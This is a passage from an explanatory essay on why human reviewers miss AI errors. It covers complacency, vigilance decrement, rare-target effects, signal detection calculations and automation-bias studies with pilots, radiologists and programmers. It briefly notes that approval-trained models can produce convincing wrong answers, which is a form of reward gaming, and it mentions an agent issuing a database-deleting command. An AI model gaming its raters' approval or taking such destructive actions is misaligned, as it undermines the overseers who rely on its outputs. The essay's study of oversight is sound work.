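Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh replied, according to Prinzel, that the session was fairly short and that the students had only one monitoring task. The point about length is weak, since the session lasted two hours and their own participants became complacent after about 20 minutes. The point about the single task is much stronger, because their second experiment tested it directly. The radar experiment may also have discouraged neglect by requiring all the students to watch for aircraft whose altitude reading had been replaced by three Xs. The aid didn't help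 with that, so they had to keep scanning the numbers that would reveal a conflict.

Other critics, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), object to the concept of complacency itself. In *Human factors and folk models*, they call it a folk model, an everyday explanation that has gained scientific standing without earning it. They argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure, that no observation could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

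A 1987 plane crash at Detroit illustrates the difficulty. It killed 154 people after the crew took off without extending the flaps and slats on the wings. Investigators found that the crew had not used the checklist that would have revealed the mistake, and that the system meant to warn them of it was not working. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to the crew's "complacent reliance" on automation. "Complacent" describes the crew's state of mind, but the main evidence for it is that they didn't use the checklist. If that failure is the proof that they were complacent, complacency can't also explain why it happened.

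Dekker and Hollnagel recommend paying less attention to uncertain mental states and more to what people actually do. Parasuraman and Manzey's review partly meets this recommendation because it defines complacency by behaviour: how often someone checks, and whether they miss failures or react late as a result. Under that definition, someone could show that a particular reviewer was not complacent. The criticism also does fairly little to weaken the 1993 experiment, because its measured result, 33% against 82%, is the same whatever people call it.

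The definition requires a standard for good monitoring, but Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued in *Attention and complacency* that the experiments had not supplied one. Someone with three tasks can't watch the gauges continuously, and may miss a ten-second fault while properly attending to the fuel. Even a person who divided their attention perfectly would miss some faults, so a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would look.

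*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* measured how much people lost by the way they divided their attention in a flight simulation like the one from 1993. According to the model, the best checking strategy didn't depend on how reliable the automation was. People whose automation had constant, high reliability strayed from that strategy in ways that hurt their performance, which supports the claim that they monitored poorly. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made it less efficient, so the paper concludes that complacency doesn't explain the poor results.

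In the 1992 report, the variable group caught far more faults than the constant group, yet did no worse at steering or managing fuel. Neglecting the gauges therefore brought the constant group no measurable benefit on its other tasks. That counts against a purely rational explanation of the neglect, though participants had instructions to concentrate on those other tasks and may have just been following them.

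### When a check is worth its cost

Moray and Inagaki's argument also applies to AI review. A reviewer who checks less as a system improves may be saving effort sensibly, and a simple calculation can distinguish this from negligence.

Let *e* be the error rate, *h* the hit rate when the reviewer does check, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of a check. If the reviewer approves an output unread, the expected loss is *eL*. If the reviewer checks it, the organisation pays *c* and still loses *L* whenever the check misses an error, for an expected total of *c* + *e*(1 − *h*)*L*. Checking is the cheaper choice when

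*ehL* > *c*.

Checking is worthwhile when the error rate times the hit rate (*h*) times the loss (*L*) exceeds the effort of the check (*c*). Dividing both sides by *hL* shows that the error rate must exceed *c*/(*hL*).

A five-minute check by someone whose time costs $60 an hour costs $5. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors and a missed error costs $1,000, checking breaks even at an error rate of 5/(0.8 × 1,000), or 0.625%. If a missed error costs $100,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.00625%, or one error in 16,000 outputs.

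| Loss from a missed error | Error rate | Average loss a $5 check prevents | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2% | $16 | Yes |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | $4 | No |
| $100,000 | 2% | $1,600 | Yes |
| $100,000 | 0.5% | $400 | Yes |

A reviewer who stops checking when the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% is right if each error costs $1,000 but badly wrong if each costs $100,000.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, which also cost money. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of sound outputs and each wrong rejection costs $100 in repeated work, a check effectively costs about $7, and the threshold for a $1,000 error rises to roughly 0.87%. Outputs also differ in risk. An agent's commands to run some tests and to delete a customer database may appear in identical boxes, and a reviewing habit that suits the average command can be disastrous when the command deletes the database.

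The reviewer also spends the five minutes checking, while the company or its customers usually bear most of the loss from a missed error. If missing a $1,000 error causes the reviewer only $50 worth of embarrassment and extra work, checking is worth the reviewer's trouble only when more than 12.5% of outputs are faulty. Holding reviewers accountable is one way to narrow the gap between their loss and the total loss.

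A reviewer who wants to follow the rule has to know the error rate, but may know only how many errors they have found. Poor checking therefore makes the system look better than it is, which seems to justify checking poorly. For example, someone who catches 20% of errors when the true rate is 2% will find a fault in 0.4% of outputs. That is below the 0.625% threshold, so they may conclude that checking isn't worthwhile, even though a careful check would prevent $16 of losses for $5.

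### Ten thousand outputs

A better AI system can fail to give better results if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 outputs, 2% of which contain an error. Its reviewers catch 80% of the 200 errors, and the other 40 reach customers. The company then switches to a system with an error rate of 0.5%, which produces 50 errors in the same number of outputs. If reviewers catch only 20% of those, 40 errors still reach customers.

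A fall from 80% to 20% is larger than the gap in the flight experiment. At that experiment's hit rates, reviewers would miss 36 errors on the old system (82% caught) and about 34 on the new one (33% caught). The company would still see almost no benefit from an AI system four times as accurate. The comparison is only illustrative, because the flight groups differed in how steady the automation was, not in how often it was wrong.

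Whether lax checking is a problem for the company depends on how much each error costs. If each error costs $1,000, carefully reviewing everything from the new system would cost $50,000 and prevent 40 errors worth $40,000, so the company might reasonably review only the riskier outputs. If each error costs $100,000, the 40 errors that lax reviewers miss would cost $4 million. Reviewers who still caught 80% of errors would miss only ten, which would cost $1 million. Lax checking would therefore lose the company $3 million while saving at most $50,000 of reviewers' time.

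The problem would be hard to see from the approval rate. Ignoring false alarms, the approval rate rises from 98.4% to 99.9%, but it would have risen to 99.6% even if the hit rate had stayed at 80%.

### Reviewers with other work, and those without

The complacency experiments predict that detection will drop most among people who review alongside other work, such as a developer who approves an agent's commands while writing code. The developer should catch a much smaller share of bad commands than when reviewing is their only task, and a smaller share still if the agent has behaved consistently for some time. Experienced developers are unlikely to be exempt from this decline.

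People who only review should do much better, at least at first. The participants who watched only gauges caught almost every fault, and Thackray and Touchstone's students caught about nine in ten conflicts with or without the aid. But every conflict the students missed came in the last half hour, and detection often declines over long sessions even without competing work.

Full-time reviewers of AI output may also do worse than people watching gauges, who could see that a pointer had moved if they looked at the right gauge at the right moment and paid attention. A reviewer can read "Ridership rose 18%" with complete attention and see nothing wrong until they check page 23 of the annual report. Checking takes time away from the next item in the queue, so a reviewer with a quota has competing work even if reviewing is their only job. Removing other duties should therefore help reviewers more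 with errors visible on the page than with errors they can find only by looking elsewhere.

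## Why rare errors and long sessions lower detection

Even a reviewer who has no other duties and is trying hard to find errors will miss some. The share they miss tends to grow as the session gets longer and as errors get rarer.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft watched for blips from German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

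In Mackworth's "Clock Test", people watched a pointer move round in steps and reported each double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review, reports that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, the decline was typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

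*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, compares early results from three laboratories. In two of them, people detected roughly 70% of signals at the start and just over 50% by the end. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline. Some think that continuous watching is hard work and uses up attention faster than it recovers. This fits the findings that the decline is steeper when events come quickly, and that people do worse when events come at irregular intervals and they can't rest in between. Others blame underload, where the task is so dull that people start doing it mindlessly. Adams and colleagues found some evidence for this in the 1960s. They had people monitor between 6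 and 36 sources for several hours and saw little or no decline, although people still missed many signals. But when Jerison gave people three displays to watch, the decline began with the first signal.

Mind-wandering is a third possible explanation, though either boredom or tiredness could set it off. In a fourth explanation, which involves no failure of attention, Craig suggested that people expect too many signals at first and report fewer as they learn the true rate. His analysis of 30 published studies supported this. According to the 2025 history, each explanation is partly right, and several causes often operate together.

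### Rare targets in visual search

In the Clock Test, a moment's inattention was enough to miss a signal for good. Reviewers of AI output, like airport screeners and radiologists, can usually look for as long as they like. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes how he, Horowitz and Kenner tested in 2005 whether people still miss rare things under those conditions. They had non-experts search for tools in cluttered pictures designed to be as ambiguous as baggage X-rays.

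*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for driving hazards, skin lesions and signs of cancer in mammograms.

Professionals also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Each added mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, who together missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session,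 where cancers made up half the cases, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. They knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity was not the only difference between the settings. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. But flagging a healthy case in the laboratory had no consequences for a patient, so the radiologists may have been more willing to do it there. Wolfe reports similar effects among newly trained airport screeners and specialists reading cervical cancer tests.

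### Ability and suspicion

Signal detection theory can show how far a reviewer's hit rate could fall without the reviewer becoming any worse at recognizing errors. Suppose the reviewer gives each output a score for how suspicious it seems. Sound outputs score 0 on average and faulty ones score higher, but the scores in each group vary with a standard deviation of 1, so some sound outputs seem more suspicious than some faulty ones.

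The distance between the two averages is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). (In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate.) A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The criterion is the suspicion score above which the reviewer rejects an output.

If a missed error and a wrong rejection are equally costly, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting an output only when it is more likely to be faulty than sound. With *e* for the error rate and normally distributed scores, the best criterion is

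*x* = d′/2 + ln((1 − *e*)/*e*)/d′.

The hit rate is then Φ(d′ − *x*) and the false alarm rate Φ(−*x*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, this gives:

| Error rate | Best criterion | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones in all three rows. When errors are rare, most outputs that look slightly suspicious are sound, so a rejection is justified only when an output looks very suspicious. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, this reviewer catches about 10 errors, misses about 90, and wrongly rejects about five sound outputs, for a total of about 95 mistakes. Approving everything unread would produce 100. Keeping the criterion at 1.0 would catch 84 of the errors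 but wrongly reject about 1,570 sound outputs.

Missed errors are usually more costly than wrong rejections, however. If a missed error costs *k* times as much, the best criterion becomes

*x* = d′/2 + ln((1 − *e*)/(*ek*))/d′.

If a missed error costs $1,000 and a wrong rejection costs $100, *k* is 10. At an error rate of 1%, this raises the optimal hit rate from 10% to 44%, with false alarms on 1.6% of sound outputs. A *k* of 99 exactly offsets the rarity of errors, so the reviewer should go back to catching 84% of errors and wrongly rejecting 16% of sound outputs.

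The radiologists' results show why the equal-cost figures predict people's behavior poorly. Their hit and false alarm rates in the clinic correspond to a d′ of about 1.4. Someone with that d′ who tried only to minimize total mistakes would have caught fewer than 1% of cancers, but the radiologists caught 70%. They evidently treated a missed cancer as much worse than a false alarm. Their laboratory results correspond to a d′ of about 1.8, so a stricter criterion in the clinic may not explain the whole difference between the two settings, though both estimates are rough.

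### Which of the two changes

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on rare targets consistently finds a stricter criterion rather than lower sensitivity. It also describes a leading account that adds a quitting threshold, how long a person searches before concluding that nothing is there. A reviewer who rarely finds errors may therefore demand more evidence before rejecting an output and spend less time looking for it.

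Whether the criterion becomes stricter seems to depend on feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% without telling them. People who learned after each answer whether they were right became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue, while those who got no feedback became more willing. Their d′ barely changed in either case.

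Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found something similar in visual search. With feedback, people missed more targets when targets were rare. Without feedback, they missed about as many as when targets were common but raised more false alarms, perhaps because they suspected they were overlooking targets.

Many reviewers of AI output get little feedback, and what they do get is probably mostly about false alarms, which gives them good reason to flag less. A programmer whose sound change is rejected will complain the same afternoon, while a missed bug may not surface for months. So reviewers may not become fussier as errors get rarer, even though the results above might suggest that people who get little feedback will.

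*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that the criterion is the main cause. In the experiment, 60 people searched for a T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they were asked whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. In most of the analyses, mind-wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. But participants got no feedback, and Lyu and Cox found no shift towards a stricter criterion without feedback, so mind-wandering may have accounted for so much of the effect because the criterion shifted little.

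The argument over why detection falls during long sessions is older. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that people's criterion became stricter during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that people's sensitivity (d′) fell. *The vigilance decrement* traces the dispute from there. A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority. But a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity when people raise almost no false alarms to begin with. They can't raise many fewer, so only their hit rate falls.

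In 2016, Thomson and colleagues had people watch for words that named four-legged animals. They added similar words, such as the names of other creatures, to provoke more false alarms. When they compared only those words with the targets, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared, but the stricter criterion remained. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a different method and found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. Another team applied their method to a larger set of data and found evidence of lapses but not of lower sensitivity.

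### Why the cause matters for the remedy

A reviewer whose criterion is too strict already notices some of the errors they let through, and needs a reason, such as a payoff, to act on weaker suspicions. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better with unequal rewards than with equal ones, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Feedback can also help if it leads people to expect more errors. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, researchers tried seven remedies in one project, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked.

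Those bursts also increased false alarms, as a looser criterion normally does. Simply telling people that the targets matter is less promising. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* concludes from Wolfe's research that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over the effect.

Changing the payoffs is a poor remedy for lost sensitivity. If a tired reviewer's d′ has fallen from 2 to 1, they can still catch 84% of errors, but only by rejecting half of all sound outputs. Rest may restore the lost sensitivity, as breaks did in Mackworth's experiments. Better evidence, such as a link from each figure in a summary to its source, can raise d′ above its original level. If 1% of outputs contain errors, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, raising d′ from 2 to 3 increases the hit rate at the optimal threshold from 10% to 49%, while the false alarm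 rate stays close to 0.1%.

To tell the causes apart, an organisation needs both the hit rate, which it can estimate with planted errors, and the false alarm rate. If both fall, reviewers have probably started to require stronger evidence before flagging an error, or stopped paying attention part of the time. If the hit rate falls while the false alarm rate holds steady or rises, it is more likely that reviewers have become worse at distinguishing errors from correct output, unless false alarms were already too rare to fall much further.

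### From screens to prose and code

The Clock Test is a poor model for reviewing a report because its double step is over in a moment, while a wrong sentence stays on the page. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline during a watch when the signals last. Readers still get tired, but the 20 to 35 minutes of the vigilance experiments don't establish a limit on how long someone can review code. Permission prompts are more like the Clock Test because they are short and come one after another, and people block them less often as a session goes on.

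Visual search is closer to reviewing a document, because the searcher decides when to stop. But most of the experiments used pictures with one target or none, while a report can be wrong in many places. Suppose a report makes 40 claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. About a third of such reports will contain an error, so errors are common per report but rare per claim. Experiments with at most one target per picture can't show which rate would determine the reviewer's criterion for flagging an error.

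Finding one error can also make people less likely to find another. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", although Wolfe notes that stopping the search early explains only some cases. In others, finding the first target directs attention towards things that resemble it. When he and two colleagues added a picture of a gorilla to a set of chest scans, 20 of the 24 radiologists searching for small white lung nodules failed to report it. A programmer who has just found three badly named variables may similarly overlook a missing security check.

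Some kinds of AI error are also much rarer than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a phone game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who is good at catching an AI system's common errors could therefore still often miss an invented court case that turns up once in 1,000 outputs.

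The experiments most like reading used single words and research proposals, and they had opposite results. Thomson's participants became stricter about what counted as a four-legged animal as the session went on. In work by Levari and colleagues that Lyu's paper describes, people became more likely to judge a proposed experiment unethical as unethical proposals became rarer. Neither task required looking anything up, which is often the hardest part of reviewing AI output.

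## Why a finished answer replaces the reviewer's own judgement

Looking something up takes effort, and a reviewer may see little need for it when the AI system has already supplied an answer. This is how automation bias begins. It can happen in a single decision and does not require a long session, rare errors or competing work.

Suppose an AI system checks a company's expense claims, and its report on a $212 dinner reads "Within policy. Recommend approval." An accountant working without the system would have to think of what could be wrong with the claim, and might check the spending limit, the date, the guest list and the employee's earlier claims. After reading the recommendation, the accountant checks only that $212 is under the limit, and never learns that the employee already claimed the same dinner in March. The accountant notices that the receipt is from a Sunday, but assumes that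 the client was in town for the weekend. Without the recommendation, the accountant might have phoned someone to ask about the date.

The recommendation shortened the search and changed how the accountant interpreted the evidence. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, whom *Black Box Warning* quotes, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information and less likely to think hard about the information they have.

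### Pilots, students and radiologists

Much of the early evidence comes from flight simulators. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) found that 75% of pilots using an electronic checklist followed it when it was wrong, compared with 25% of pilots using a paper checklist.

Mosier and colleagues (1998) gave professional pilots a false alert of an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Every pilot shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots said they would only reduce the engine's power to idle after such an alert, not shut it down. Afterwards, 67% of them recalled seeing other fire indications that had not been present. Reviewers who are asked what they checked may therefore give sincere but false answers.

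Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used students and a simpler flight task. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events needing a response, and others relied on the instruments alone. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it failed to point out, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it. The missed events could result from complacency, since the students may have stopped watching the instruments. Following the wrong recommendations is clearer evidence of automation bias, because the students were responding to the aid and had the means to check it.

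Alberdi and colleagues (2004) studied people reading mammograms with an aid that marks suspicious areas. Readers with the aid detected 21% of the cancers it had left unmarked, compared with 46% for readers without it. Those using the aid apparently took the absence of a mark as evidence that the breast was healthy. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

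Such experiments contain many more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, so they reveal little about whether the system is worth having. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with about 106,000 women. AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. An aid can improve screening overall even if it makes readers worse at catching the cancers it misses.

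People don't always accept a wrong recommendation. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, far less often than the pilots obeyed the false fire alert. Even so, 10% of the patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

### Three possible causes

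Researchers have proposed three causes of automation bias. People may accept an answer because that is easier than working one out. They may believe the machine is more likely to be right than they are. Or they may feel they share responsibility with it and so make less effort, as people often do in a group.

The first explanation predicts that people will defer more when an answer is harder to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do. Effort is a less convincing explanation for the pilots. Checking the other instruments first would have taken some effort, but shutting down an engine also makes a flight harder. Belief in the machine's authority seems to explain their actions better. Researchers have also reduced the bias by holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. This result fits the shared responsibility explanation, but it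 also fits the effort explanation, because accountability gives people a reason to make more effort.

### Right advice, wrong advice and no advice

Whether advice helps people on balance depends on how well they do with right advice, wrong advice and no advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured all three with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

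In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, even though they consulted it on only about half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%.

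Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI system's answer without critically evaluating it "cognitive surrender". The 79.8% figure probably overstates how often that happened. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach by themselves, so some participants who "followed" it would have given the same answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot misled people. Participants who said they trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. Complacency researchers have usually found a less clear link between trust and monitoring.

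In another of their experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been correct. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without rewards or feedback. Their accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice was also higher, at 45.5% compared with 30.7%. But without the chatbot, the difference was even larger, at 64.2% compared with 42.4%. Wrong advice therefore still lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points for participants with rewards and feedback, and by about 12 for the others. The figures without the chatbot come from one puzzle per person, so the larger drop may not be real, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback made the drop smaller.

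Experts working in their own field resemble professional reviewers more closely. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, an LLM system that searches medical literature, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

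The counts in the paper also make it possible to separate the questions CORA got right from those it got wrong.

| | Correct without advice | Correct with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, right advice | 45.8% | 71.0% |
| Puzzles, wrong advice | 45.8% | 31.5% |
| Dermatology, right advice | 73.4% | 89.6% |
| Dermatology, wrong advice | 52.2% | 33.7% |

The physicians' unaided accuracy differs between the two dermatology rows because the questions that defeated CORA were also harder for people.

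Let *e* be the share of advice that is wrong, and let *R*, *W* and *N* be people's accuracy with right advice, wrong advice and no advice. If the questions are equally hard in each case, advice raises average accuracy when

(1 − *e*)*R* + *eW* > *N*,

which means that *e* must be below (*R* − *N*)/(*R* − *W*). For the puzzles, the limit is 25.2/39.5, or about 64%. A chatbot that was wrong half the time would still have helped these participants on average, provided they went on using it in the same way.

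This is a lenient test of human oversight, though, because it compares a person with advice to the same person without it. An organisation that has people review an AI system's answers also needs to know whether the reviewed answers are better than the system's alone. In the dermatology study they were worse. CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, about five percentage points more than the physicians who used it. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. These were exam-style questions, however, and a physician with a real patient may have information that the AI system lacks.

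Training people to evaluate AI output may not stop it from replacing their own judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The group given recommendations without errors scored 84.9% on average, while the group given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

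The second figure averages cases with sound advice and cases with faulty advice. If the two groups did equally well on the sound ones, the second group must have scored about 62% on the faulty ones, a fall of 23 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better by themselves, or whether the course helped.

### When people rely on AI too little

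Some of CORA's lost accuracy came from physicians rejecting good advice. When a physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, the physician kept the wrong answer 36% of the time.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to an LLM helped physicians little. They gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so either the physicians didn't get answers that good from it, or they got them and didn't use them. In more recent trials summarised by *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better with AI than without it, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

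According to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians' scepticism often comes from not being able to see how an LLM obtained the evidence for its diagnosis. The same physician may reject good advice in one case and accept bad advice in the next, so urging reviewers to trust AI less would not necessarily improve their decisions. It could make them reject more sound outputs as well as more faulty ones.

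### Judging what a model has written

The physicians and puzzle-solvers had to produce an answer with advice available, whereas reviewers more often have to judge whether existing work is correct. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this kind of judgement with 86 programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is not. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an LLM-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct. Half of the assertions were incorrect.

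The programmers recognised 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones. They were about equally confident either way, and neither experience nor skill in the programming language predicted how well they did. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people who missed silent defects in an agent's code were often highly confident.

One function in the experiment returns the elements two lists share, without repeats. The incorrect assertion for it looks plausible but fails when the first list contains the same element twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. On average, programmers took 97 seconds to accept an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds to recognise one as incorrect.

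In signal detection terms, the programmers had a hit rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. Someone with the same d′ but no bias towards accepting would have been right about roughly 62% of the correct assertions and 62% of the incorrect ones. The programmers' bias explains why they did so much worse on incorrect assertions, but removing it would hardly have changed their overall accuracy, which was low mainly because they could barely tell the two kinds apart.

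Kaufman and Murali suggest that programmers may be inclined to accept what AI writes, or that it may be harder to see that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right. They did not include assertions written by people, so their experiment can't show which explanation is correct. If the second is, reviewers would have the same trouble with a colleague's work.

### Why fluent text may make it worse

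People's mistakes often come with warning signs. A colleague who is unsure of a figure may write "roughly" or "I think", and a student who has misunderstood a topic tends to write about it vaguely. An LLM's wrong answers can be as detailed and well written as its right ones, so reviewers may not get these clues. Shaw (Wharton Executive Education, 2026) similarly writes that AI "speaks with confidence" and "carries few markers of doubt". Training a model on human approval can also make its wrong answers more convincing, because raters may reward an answer that looks right whether or not it is.

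Fluent text also often includes reasons. A cockpit alert is a few words long, and the pilot has to find out whether anything supports it, but an LLM can give an argument for its conclusion. A reviewer may read the argument, find it coherent, and feel that they have checked the conclusion.

All this is plausible, but there is little evidence that fluency itself strengthens automation bias. Sánchez treats the idea as an untested hypothesis. Shaw and Nave believe that fluent, confident answers discourage scrutiny, but their chatbot was always fluent, so they had no comparison. Testing the idea would require giving people the same wrong answers in polished and clumsy wording. Fluency is not necessary for the bias, since every pilot in the 1998 study obeyed an alert that came with no argument.

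### Whether explanations help or only persuade

An explanation could help a reviewer by exposing a faulty step or pointing to evidence worth checking, or it could just make the answer more persuasive. Kaufman and Murali tested this by adding comments in plain English to some of the assertions. The comments did not significantly improve the programmers' accuracy, even when they described the assertion exactly. When the comments left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no comment, and they felt more confident. Their accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments but not significantly lower than with no comment, so the incomplete comments may have been no worse than none.

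*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over the control group. The diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points and the list added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

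Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses give this little support. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6% of the time. The benefit may have come more from radiologists accepting right answers, and partly from GPT-4 being right more often, in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. Radiologists who saw the list of alternative diagnoses followed GPT-4's wrong first choice 80% of the time, which is surprising, because seeing alternatives ought to encourage doubt. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and not always the same ones, so differences between the cases could explain some of the gap between the list and the other formats.

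Explanations can also be visual, such as an image that highlights the part of a scan behind a diagnosis. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

Citations seem more promising because they give the reviewer something to check outside the AI system's own text, but they can also mislead. In the dermatology study, Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. When CORA was right and the physicians had been wrong, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physicians had been right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no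 support for CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source supported it.

The physicians did look for support, and its absence protected them well. But Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations, so the citations may not have caused all the difference. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

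How a reviewer can use an explanation may matter more than whether there is one. When Kaufman and Murali had ten more programmers think aloud, the easier assertions tended to be those that people could compare piece by piece with the description of what the function should do. A citation allows the same kind of comparison, but only if the reviewer checks exactly what the source covers. The reviewer who was misled by page 9 of the bus company's report did not check this.

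## How watching instead of doing erodes the knowledge that checking needs

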